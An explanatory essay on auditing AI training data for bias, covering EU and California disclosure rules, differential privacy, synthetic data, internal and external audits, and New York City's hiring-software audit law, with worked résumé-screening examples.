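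- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

A company that sells résumé-screening software could therefore use applicants' ethnicity to measure an impact ratio, but could not keep the ethnicity column to target advertisements.

Article 4a permits this kind of check but does not require it. It states explicitly that deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, have no obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have a separate duty under Article 10 to examine their data for bias. That duty will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

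Supporters think the change will help companies that want to test their systems. The law firm DLA Piper, in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), expects it to give them a clearer way to test for discrimination in recruitment, credit scoring, insurance pricing and medical triage.

The EU's data protection authorities gave cautious support when the law was still a proposal. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), they accepted that undetected bias could do wider harm than using sensitive data to find it. But they worried about abuse and wanted to limit the exception to serious cases. They also objected that the European Commission, which drafted the law, had weakened the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the stricter wording, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary, *Digital Omnibus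 on AI has been published* (2026).

A critic more worried about discrimination could object that a company with something to hide can choose not to look for bias. Two of the safeguards also make outside checks harder. The ban on access by other parties could prevent a company from sharing the ethnicity column with an independent auditor, although Article 4a does not say whether a contractor working on the company's instructions counts as another party. Once a company has corrected a bias and deleted the column, nobody can use the column to verify the company's calculation.

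### Differential privacy hides small groups best

A company could publish statistics about its data instead of the records themselves, but exact totals can expose individuals, as the example of the 51st applicant shows. Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise to each published result. A method *M* satisfies it if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

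Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

Here exp(ε) is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power ε. If ε is 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.11, so including any one person can make a result at most 11% more likely. An observer therefore learns very little about whether that person is in the data. The guarantee holds whatever else the observer knows or later finds out, which makes it much stronger than removing names. But each release weakens the protection. Ten results with an ε of 0.1 can together reveal as much as one with an ε of 1.

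Before publishing a count, a company usually adds noise drawn from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero. The noise has a typical size (standard deviation) of √2/ε, or about 14 when ε is 0.1. This size is the same for large and small counts, because adding or removing one person changes any count by at most one.

Suppose the company publishes how many people it hired from each group, and everyone already knows how many applied. The table includes the men and women in the résumé data, plus a small ethnic group.

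| Group | Applicants | Hired | Typical noise | Noise as a share of hires | Typical range of the published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 6,000 | 1,800 | ±14 | 0.8% | 29.8% to 30.2% |
| Women | 4,000 | 800 | ±14 | 1.8% | 19.6% to 20.4% |
| Small ethnic group | 50 | 10 | ±14 | 141% | below 0% to 48% |

The published figures show the gap between men and women almost perfectly, but they are useless for the small group. The company might report a selection rate of 48% or a negative number of hires for that group when the true rate is 20%.

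With ε at 1, the typical noise falls to 1.4 hires, and the small group's rate usually comes out between 17% and 23%. Chance alone would typically move the number of hires by almost three, so the noise would no longer be the main source of error. But the privacy guarantee is much weaker, since one person's data could make a result up to 2.7 times as likely.

Developers can also apply differential privacy during training, by limiting how much each example can change the model and adding noise to every adjustment. This restricts what the model can memorise about one person, but makes small groups harder to learn about. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2019 that it reduced accuracy more for underrepresented groups than for others, so a company that protects its training data this way can make its model less fair.

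### What synthetic data keep and lose

A company can also publish synthetic data, which are records that a model generates to resemble the real ones. They may preserve overall patterns without describing any actual person. Whether they preserve a bias depends on which patterns the model has learned.

A generator that learned how often the company hired men and women would reproduce the impact ratio of 0.67. One that matched the totals for sex and hiring, but not the link between them, would give both sexes a selection rate of 26%, so the ratio would be 1 and the gap would disappear. A generator might also reproduce the hiring gap but not the fact that most applicants with career breaks are women. An auditor would then see the gap without seeing that career breaks can act as a proxy for sex.

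Small groups are again at a disadvantage, because the generator has few examples of them to learn from. It may leave out a group of 50 applicants or make its members look too much like everyone else. If it copies their records too closely, it can expose real people. Adding differential privacy to the generator limits that risk but reintroduces noise.

Synthetic data can help test an auditor's software, or measure a gap that the company has confirmed the generator preserves. But the company makes the data itself, and an outsider who finds no gap cannot tell whether the real records contain one. To find out, someone has to compare the synthetic records with the real ones, perhaps in a secure enclave, where analysts can run approved analyses but cannot take the data away.

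## What does a published summary of training data reveal?

A company that cannot publish its training data can still publish a summary of it. California and the European Union now require these summaries for many AI models. Most of those published so far name broad types of source, such as public web pages and licensed data. They can give an auditor a few leads, but they contain almost nothing that would reveal a bias.

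### Datasheets and data statements

Researchers proposed two standard forms for describing datasets in 2018, before any law required one. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposes a form modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. In a datasheet, the makers of a dataset explain why they created it, who paid for it, what each record represents, and how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data. They also state whether the data identify groups, for example by age or gender, and how many records each group has.

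Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for collections of text and speech. A data statement describes the people who produced the language and, separately, the people who labelled it, including their age, gender, ethnicity and first language. It also specifies which variety of a language the data contain. For example, "English" would be an incomplete description of a collection with hardly any African American English.

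These questions directly address representation bias and label bias, but nobody had to answer them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study in which only 44.2% of models on the hosting site Hugging Face had a "model card", a similar form that describes a model.

### What California and the EU ask for

California's AB 2013 lists twelve topics but lets developers choose the format. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their developers must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The table compares that template with the current California text, as reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35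 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

| Item | California | EU template | Does it help to find bias? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets, a description of the rest | Yes, if it names data that others can inspect |
| Websites | Nothing specific | The top 10% of domains scraped | Yes, for large sites |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer bought or licensed data | Yes or no, and the type of media | Hardly |
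| Size | Number of data points, in ranges | One of three ranges for each type of media | No |
| Labels | Types of labels | A description of human-labelled data | A little |
| Cleaning | Whether the developer cleaned the data, and why | Measures against illegal content | A little |
| Synthetic data | Whether the developer used any | Names of the models that wrote it, if on the market | Yes, if those models have known biases |
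| Dates | When the developer collected and first used the data | When collection took place | A little |
| Purpose | How the data serve the system's purpose | Purpose of the web crawlers | A little |
| Rights and privacy | Whether the data include copyrighted, personal or aggregate consumer information | Use of customers' data, respect for copyright opt-outs | Hardly |
| People represented | Nothing | Demographic characteristics, in some cases | Yes, if the developer answers |

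The list of websites may be the most useful item. Developers must rank the domains they scraped by the amount of content and list the top 10%. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large company that scraped ten million sites would list a million, and an auditor could count how many came from each country. But the sites of small communities would probably be among the nine million left out, and the list doesn't have to show how much text came from each site.

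A developer can leave out more about its public datasets. It must name only the "large" ones, meaning those that each make up more than 3% of its public data of a given type, such as text. If its public text data came from 50 datasets of equal size, each would make up 2%, and the developer would not have to name any of them.

For licensed data, the template requires developers to state only whether they have licences and whether those cover text, images or other media. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the deals they signed. This makes sense for copyright but not for bias, because the people portrayed unfairly in a licensed archive were not party to those deals.

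The Commission hopes that summaries will help companies that build on a model to judge the diversity of its data and prevent discrimination. The template mentions demographic characteristics twice. One question asks for them only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable, so a developer that has never measured the demographics of its data has nothing to report. The other asks for a description of scraped content, including demographic characteristics, but does not specify any groups or require any figures.

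Campaigners had asked for more. Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024) argued that anti-discrimination groups needed to know how diverse and representative the data were and how developers had filtered them. The think tank's later *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticised the Commission for settling for broad ranges instead of exact sizes and proportions. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, so one dataset in it could be 10,000 times the size of another.

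A correct answer about filtering can reveal little about what the filter removed. The EU template covers filters against illegal content but not those that select data to make a model more capable. California asks developers whether they cleaned their data and why. C4's developers could have answered truthfully that they had removed pages with offensive words, without revealing that the filter deleted a much larger share of African American English than of white-aligned English.

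Neither law requires companies to disclose who labelled the data, what instructions the labellers followed or how often they disagreed. California does require a description of the types of labels, which would help with the résumé model. An honest description would list "hired" and "not hired", so a reader could see that the model learned to copy managers' hiring decisions, though not how the managers made them.

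A complete list of contents would also leave out the reasons for the developer's choices. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, points out that outsiders do not know how the leading companies' web crawlers select pages. Earlier research suggests that such selection can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites owned by institutions. Orr argues that people cannot challenge a choice if the documentation presents it as a routine step.

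### What companies have filed in California

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* has five short paragraphs. It describes the data as "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content" and says that OpenAI uses "a variety of techniques to process our datasets". It does not name any dataset or type of label.

Anthropic's filing is longer and addresses the topics one by one, but much of it is just as general. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes its statement that Claude models learn from "billions of tokens" and argues that this figure is at least 10,000 times too low, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. The filing also states that the data "may include aggregate consumer information to the extent such information is present" in web content or acquired datasets,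 which would be true of any dataset. For some collection dates, it refers readers to each model's documentation, but Johnston found no such dates in the documentation for Claude Opus 4.7.

Johnston still considers Anthropic's filing perhaps the best of the three, and calls those of OpenAI and xAI "similarly vague". Smaller developers have been vague too. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) describes its sources as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets", which would also describe the sources of most of its competitors.

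The law firm Goodwin noted in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (January 2026) that the state had given no official guidance on how much detail is enough. The firm expected other developers to model their filings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If no court or regulator objects, these early filings may become the standard.

### What companies have filed in the EU

Blankvoort and Pandit, of Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz, of the nonprofit Mozilla, developed a method for grading the EU summaries using 242 questions. Each answer scores 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partial and 0 if it is insufficient, and important questions carry more weight. The scores produce two grades from A+ to F, one for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and one for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

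By January 2026, five months after the duty began, they had found only five documents to grade. The one for the Swiss model Apertus did best, with an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Those for Hugging Face's SmolLM3, the image generator Bria 3.2 and the Polish model Bielik each got a B+ for transparency and between a C+ and an A for usefulness. The fifth, for Microsoft's Phi-4, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness, though Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. In response to a question about whether it had used public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

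Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found no published summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They suspected that the companies were taking advantage of the period before 2 August 2026, when the European Commission could not yet impose fines. They argued that rich companies could hardly call the task too difficult when small teams had managed it.

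All six companies have since published summaries. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, the AI Accountability Lab, had found 39 summaries by 7 August (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, now has 80. It also lists 46 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, that appear to need a summary but whose summaries the lab could not find.

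| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | C | C |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) has gaps that explain its grades of C+ and D+. Where the template asks for a list of domain names, OpenAI gives only categories, such as "legal and government resources". It adds a third box, "Other", to the yes-or-no question about licences and ticks it. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but does not specify which of the many versions it used. It describes the languages as "multilingual, with strong English coverage" and gives no information about demographic groups.

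OpenAI gives a more useful answer about synthetic data, naming GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among the models that wrote it for GPT-6 Astra. A model can pick up biases from another model's outputs through subliminal learning, so an auditor who found a bias in GPT-5.5 would have a reason to look for it in GPT-6 Astra.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings* breaks the grades down by topic. For usefulness, GPT-6 Astra's summary scored 24 out of 100 on scraped data and 7 on public datasets. Nvidia's summary for its Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models scored 100 on both, so a commercial developer can publish a much more useful summary than GPT-6 Astra's.

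The grades measure how well a developer filled in the template, not how fair its data are. The assessors did not have the training data, and the template contains few questions about bias. Bria 3.2 got its A for usefulness partly because it was trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. GPT-6 Astra's section on private data scored 100 for usefulness even though it names no supplier. A developer could get top marks with a dataset that contained hardly any pictures of darker-skinned women.

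The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. Orr notes that training data was one of the most opaque areas in the December 2025 edition, particularly how developers acquire it and what it contains. The average score across all topics fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the index also changed some questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

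### Is an unchecked summary worth anything?

A reader cannot compare a summary with the data behind it, so a company can leave out whatever it likes. Disclosing detail can also hurt the company. Writers used Meta's description of its first LLaMA model against it in court, and Open Future warned that scrutiny may fall on the developers that disclose most. A company is therefore safest if its summary reveals almost nothing. Orr calls the result "transparency theater", a term from the legal scholar Evelyn Douek. In the law review article *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, Matulionyte also doubts that summaries are effective, mainly from the point of view of copyright holders.

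Defenders of summaries can reply that a false public statement creates legal risk. In the EU, a developer that breaks the rules on summaries can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But the AI Office will not check whether a developer trained on a particular work. California's law sets no penalty of its own, though general laws against deceiving consumers might apply.

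This reply works only if the statement is specific enough to be false. No evidence could contradict Anthropic's sentence about consumer information, because it is true whether or not the data contains any. But Johnston could challenge the figure of "billions of tokens" using public facts about another model. Johnston also noticed that the filing does not mention the pirated books Anthropic had downloaded, an omission outsiders could spot only because lawsuits had already revealed the downloads.

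Specific statements also help auditors know what to check. If a developer names a public dataset, anyone can download it and search it for bias, as Dodge and colleagues did with C4. They can also use membership inference to test whether the model trained on it. Naming "Common Crawl" without a version is much less useful, because an auditor would not know which pages to examine or what the developer had filtered out.

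Public grades might encourage developers to be more specific, but there is little sign of this yet. The Swiss AI Initiative told the AI Accountability Lab that it wanted to use the assessment to improve its summary, but its summary for the next version, Apertus v1.5, scored slightly lower for transparency, with a B+. OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 47 out of 100 for usefulness, though they appeared only five weeks apart.

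A regulator could get better answers by asking questions that require a number, such as what share of documents each filter removed, by dialect, because a number can be shown to be wrong. If the regulator asks whether the data includes personal information, a company can answer that it "may".

### The résumé data, described twice

The company with the résumé model could publish a summary in the style of the California filings:

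> We trained our model on a large and diverse set of job applications. The data may include personal information. We use a variety of techniques to improve quality and fairness.

Or it could publish this:

> We trained our model on 10,000 past applications, 6,000 from men and 4,000 from women. The label records whether a manager hired the applicant. Managers hired 1,800 men and 800 women. They had no written criteria, and we have no separate measure of who would have done the job well. We deleted the sex column but kept career breaks, which appear in 1,600 of the women's applications and 300 of the men's.

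The second version is only a few sentences longer. A reader can use it to calculate the impact ratio of 0.67, see that the model learned to copy managers' decisions, and identify career breaks as a possible proxy for sex. It reveals no individual application and would be little use to a rival, though figures for very small groups would need rounding or added noise.

A similar summary of web text would take more work, because the developer would have to estimate the writers' sex or ethnicity. But the developer could report how much text in each dialect the data contained before and after filtering, or how often labellers from different groups disagreed. The table showing how much text C4's word list removed from each dialect has only four rows, and a developer could publish one like it without revealing the filter's rules.

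Neither law would require the résumé company to publish even a vague summary. AB 2013 applies to generative AI and the EU template applies to general-purpose models, and a program that only scores job applications is neither.

If the company published the informative version, it could still lie by changing the number of women hired from 800 to 1,200. That would raise the impact ratio to 1, and no reader could tell. But if a rejected applicant later sued and obtained the hiring records, her lawyers could use them to prove that the published figure was false, whereas the vague version would contain no figure to check.

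## How far can a company's own audit be trusted?

The company with the résumé model can learn much more from its own files than outsiders can from a summary. Its staff can inspect the data, question the engineers and retrain the model. But the company also decides what its auditors look for and whether anyone else hears what they find.

### An internal audit, step by step

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a process for internal audits that draws on practice in aviation, medical devices and finance. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google. Their process has five stages, which might go like this for the résumé model:

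1. Scoping. The auditors establish what the software is for, whom it could harm and what standard it must meet, such as an impact ratio of at least 0.8. They look at similar products but hardly touch the model.
2. Mapping. They list everyone who worked on the model, interview the engineers and start a table of ways it could fail. An engineer tells them that "suitable" only means that a manager hired the applicant.
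3. Artefact collection. They gather the documents that the team should have written, including a datasheet, and ask for any that are missing. The datasheet reveals that 1,600 of the 1,900 applicants with career breaks are women.
4. Testing. They calculate selection rates, try to provoke failures, and rank each risk by its likelihood and severity. They find an impact ratio of 0.67 in the hiring records.
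5. Reflection. They compare the results with the standard from the first stage and agree on repairs with the engineers. Managers use their report to decide whether to release the model. The auditors also file the documents, so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

Raji and colleagues worked through audits of two imaginary products. A smile detector for photo booths could go ahead after changes such as more varied training pictures, but a tool for predicting child abuse might have to be cancelled. They left open which products a company should audit and how close to equal the results for different groups must be.

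### What insiders alone can do

Insiders can trace a gap to its source. Suppose the 10,000 applications came from two offices.

| Office | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 600 of 2,000 (30%) | 1.00 |
| South | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 0.33 |
| Both | 1,800 of 6,000 (30%) | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 0.67 |

The whole gap comes from the South office. The auditors can retrain the model without that office's records and check whether it still favours men. An outsider with black-box access could measure this bias but would not learn that there were two offices. Retraining a large language model to test every suspected source of bias would cost far too much, so its developer would have to experiment on smaller models, and the results might not carry over to the large one.

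Insiders can also compare a dataset before and after each filter, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4. A company's own staff should have both versions.

Another advantage of internal audits, Raji and colleagues point out, is that they can stop a product's release, while outside audits tend to happen after the product has already affected people.

### The company chooses the question

Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company they examine. They warn that audits can become "acts of reputation management" and note that in industries where internal audits work well, such as aviation, such audits are only one part of a wider system of checks.

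A company can get a good audit result without falsifying anything. It can choose a flattering measure, leave out its riskiest product or test the model in unrealistically simple conditions. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that developers should test a system under different design choices and inputs, because unfairness can arise in the model, in the product around it or in society.

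### Amazon kept its findings private

Amazon's recruiting tool is the best-known case of a company finding bias in its own system. Dastin reports that a team of about a dozen people in Edinburgh built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", downgraded graduates of two women's colleges, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

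Amazon's engineers found the bias in the company's recruiting tool and tried to fix it, which is much of what an internal audit should do. The public learned of the bias only in October 2018, three years after Amazon noticed it, because five people spoke anonymously to Reuters. Bias may not have been the main reason Amazon dropped the project, since the tool also recommended unqualified people almost at random.

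Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations. Without a published audit, outsiders cannot tell whether those recommendations kept any woman from getting a job.

### Twitter published its study

Twitter cropped photographs for previews using software trained on records of where people look in a picture. The software cropped each photograph around the point it predicted would attract the most attention. In September 2020, users posted tall images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and the preview often showed the white one. Twitter replied that it had tested the software for bias before launch and found none.

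The company then ran a larger test and published it as *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). Its researchers paired photographs of people from different groups and recorded which person the software kept in the crop. The software favoured women over men and white people over Black people. Even a tiny difference in scores could decide the result, because the software always chose the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and the other 0.50, it would choose the first every time.

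The researchers concluded that measures of fairness were not enough to judge automatic cropping, because people should be able to choose how a photograph presents them. Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically. It also released the code, and outsiders found more biases in a public contest that August, including one towards younger and slimmer faces.

Twitter's two tests of the same product produced opposite results, and outsiders could check only the second. But the second test is a less impressive example of openness than it first appears, because users had already exposed the problem and Twitter could give up automatic cropping without losing much. The study also measured the crops rather than the eye-tracking data, so it did not establish what in that data had caused the bias.

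### What system cards report

Leading AI developers usually release a new model with a system card, a long report on its tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, has more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering is a public test from 2021. A typical question describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which was forgetful. In one version, the text does not contain the answer, so a model should reply that it cannot tell. In the other, the text makes clear that the 22-year-old was forgetful.

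| Version | Correct answers | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Text does not contain the answer | 100% | 0.03% |
| Text contains the answer | 89.9% | −0.91% |

A positive bias score means the model's errors tend to match stereotypes. The slightly negative score means that when the right answer would have confirmed a stereotype, the model was a little more likely to say it could not tell.

These results are good, but the test is easy. Bai and colleagues found that models can pass tests of this kind and still make biased associations. Anthropic's section on bias also covers politics and elections, but not decisions about hiring or loans. Anthropic ran the question-answering test without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation). Karvonen and Marks found large gaps only after they added realistic instructions and details.

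Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for political even-handedness by giving it 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing viewpoints and having another Claude model grade the answers. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic designed the test itself and described it in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). OpenAI also built its own test of political bias and found that its GPT-5 models did better than earlier ones, according to Fox News. Anthropic has released its test, so outsiders can at least run it themselves and criticise it.

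System cards contain much less about the training data. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and mentions removing duplicates. It promises fair pay for the workers who rate answers, but does not say who they are or what instructions they follow. The card's "Training data review" section has headings on whether the model noticed that it was being graded, exercises in using a computer, and cheating and lying during training. Anthropic evidently has staff who examine training data for problems, but social bias is not among the problems listed there.

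OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data in one sentence, as "diverse datasets" that OpenAI filtered, partly to reduce personal information. None of the seven safety points that open the card concerns bias between groups. In one of them, OpenAI credits the model's better behaviour partly to the composition of its early training data, but the section on data does not describe what changed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's next card, Mowshowitz (2026) headed one part "The Usual Model Training Summary".

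### The arithmetic of a passed audit

How much a passed audit should reassure an outsider depends on how common bias is, how often the audit misses it, and how honestly the company reports the result. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody knows the real rates.

Suppose 1,000 companies each audit a dataset, and 400 of the datasets have a serious bias. The audits catch 70% of the biased datasets and wrongly fail 5% of the sound ones, so 120 biased datasets and 570 sound ones pass. A pass therefore lowers the chance that a dataset is biased from 40% to 17% (120/690).

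Now suppose the companies suppress half of all failures and report them as passes. This adds 140 biased datasets and 15 sound ones.

| Reporting | Biased datasets reported as passing | Sound datasets reported as passing | Chance that a reported pass is biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 120 | 570 | 17% |
| Half of failures suppressed | 260 | 585 | 31% |
| All failures suppressed | 400 | 600 | 40% |

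A company can do almost as much damage without lying. Suppose it tries three measures of bias, each as good as the original audit, and publishes whichever gives a pass. If the measures' errors are independent, a biased dataset has a 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, chance of passing at least one of them, and almost every sound dataset will pass. The chance that a dataset reported as passing is seriously biased is then 30%. Real measures share some errors, so the effect would usually be smaller, but readers cannot correct for it unless they know how many measures the company tried.

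A company that fails its audit may also keep quiet instead of reporting a pass. A company that reports a pass then still has a 17% chance of having biased data, and silence becomes a bad sign, because 140 of the 155 companies that hide a failure (90%) have biased data. But outsiders can conclude this only if they know which companies ran an audit. If another 1,000 companies with similar data never ran one, the silent group grows to 1,155 companies, of which 47% have biased data, and the hidden failures are much harder to spot.

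### What makes an internal audit more credible

If a company announces the audit, the measure, the groups and the pass mark before anyone sees the results, it cannot pick a more favorable measure afterwards, and outsiders will notice if no report appears. Running the same tests on every model has a similar effect, because readers can see when the company drops a test. Raji and colleagues cite surveys in which a fixed method made companies more willing to accept the results of tax audits, but this does not show that outsiders have reason to believe an audit's results.

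Published corrections also help build trust. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to its system card, and in September 2026 it revised the model's health scores after finding that it had set up the test incorrectly.

Requiring managers to sign a statement gives them a personal reason to check it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed US company must certify its financial reports. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report risks up to 20 years in prison. Statements about bias in training data generally carry no comparable personal risk. As with public summaries, a signature would mean little unless the statement was specific enough to be proved false.

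Auditors also need protection from the people whose work they examine. A company's internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to its records and staff, and their professional standards call for the head of audit to report to the board. AI ethics teams have had less security. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two of Raji's co-authors, led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Google fired Mitchell two months later, saying she had broken its code of conduct. Rumman Chowdhury, who reviewed Twitter's cropping study, led the company's machine-learning ethics team until Twitter laid off most of its members in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company.

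Whistleblowers matter most when a company hides a failure, as the Amazon case shows, but the law protects them unevenly. California's SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which do not include ordinary bias. US job-discrimination law forbids employers from punishing workers who object to practices they reasonably believe are discriminatory, which could cover an engineer who complains about hiring software. The EU AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. Protection is usually weaker for someone who takes internal documents to a newspaper.

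Even if few people ever used whistleblower protection, it could give managers less reason to hide a failure, because they would know that the failure might leak. But whistleblowers can reveal only what somebody inside the company has found, so they can't help with a bias that the audit missed.

Companies can also follow ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, manage its data and carry out regular internal audits. An outside body, usually paid by the company, can certify that the company does this. The certificate covers the company's process but not the fairness of its data. The résumé company could meet the standard with an impact ratio of 0.67, as long as it had recorded the risk and decided how to handle it.

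### Would a duty to publish stop companies from looking?

If companies must publish what their audits find, some may decide not to audit. A bad result can drive away customers, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it to show that the company knew about the problem. A company that never calculates its impact ratio avoids both risks. In the example of 1,000 companies, the audits catch 280 biased datasets. If half of the companies stopped auditing because they had to publish, the audits would catch only about 140. Private audits might then do more good than public ones, provided that companies fix the problems they find.

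One reply is to require companies to do the audit as well as publish it, so that they gain nothing by staying ignorant. The EU will require the audit itself for high-risk systems, whose providers must examine their data for bias from December 2027. The US hiring guidelines took a similar approach by allowing agencies to infer adverse impact from missing records. A company could still comply by doing a weak audit, so the rule would need to specify how to measure bias and which groups to compare.

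Another reply is to protect companies that look for problems and fix them. US credit law already does this to a limited extent. If a lender tests itself for discrimination and corrects what it finds, government agencies and rejected applicants generally cannot use the results against it. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending in fictitious applicants, and not analysis of existing loan files. A similar rule for hiring would protect the résumé company if it tested its model with invented applicants, but not if it counted the 1,800 men and 800 women in its own records. To encourage companies to examine their training data, a rule would have to protect such counts too.

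## What do outside auditors add, and who should choose and pay them?

An outside auditor has no product to sell, so its approval should be more credible than the company's own. But the company often chooses the auditor, pays the fee, supplies the data and has some control over the report. Each of these arrangements can bring back the problems of an internal audit.

### Who the outside auditors are

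| Auditor | Who chooses and pays | What the auditor can see | What the auditor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired by the company | The company | Whatever the contract allows, sometimes including code and data | Whatever the contract allows |
| Required by law | Often still the company | The records that the law calls for | A summary in a set form |
| Uninvited researcher or journalist | A university, charity or newspaper | The model's outputs and public records | Anything lawful |

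Uninvited auditors are the most independent and have the least access, but they can still get products changed. After Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published their tests of face analysis in 2018, all three companies they had tested released new versions within months. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon's system, which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% of them. Microsoft and IBM said they had improved their training data, but outsiders could check only the systems' outputs.

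Companies can also shut out uninvited auditors. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were collecting political advertisements from its platform. The company said their methods broke its privacy rules.

### What New York City's audit measures

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, *Null Compliance*, 2024). An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the software.

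The auditor calculates impact ratios for each sex, each ethnicity and each combination of the two, such as Black women. The law does not cover age or disability. The auditor is not allowed to guess anyone's ethnicity, so the calculation excludes applicants who did not state theirs, but the summary must include the number excluded. The auditor may also leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

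Many hiring tools produce a score instead of a yes or no. For these tools, the city's rules require auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose a version of the résumé model scores 10,000 applicants, and the employer interviews the top 1,000.

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 4,000 | |
| Score above the median | 3,100 (51.7%) | 1,900 (47.5%) | 0.92 |
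| Score in the top 1,000 | 720 (12%) | 280 (7%) | 0.58 |

The employer would publish the ratio of 0.92, but 0.58 describes who gets an interview.

An employer can also rely on an audit that pools its records with those of other employers using the same software. Suppose the company that hired 30% of men and 20% of women joins a pool with 90,000 other applicants, 60% of them men, and the other employers hired 30% of both sexes. The pooled rates are 30% for men and 29% for women. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.97, although the company has not changed how it hires.

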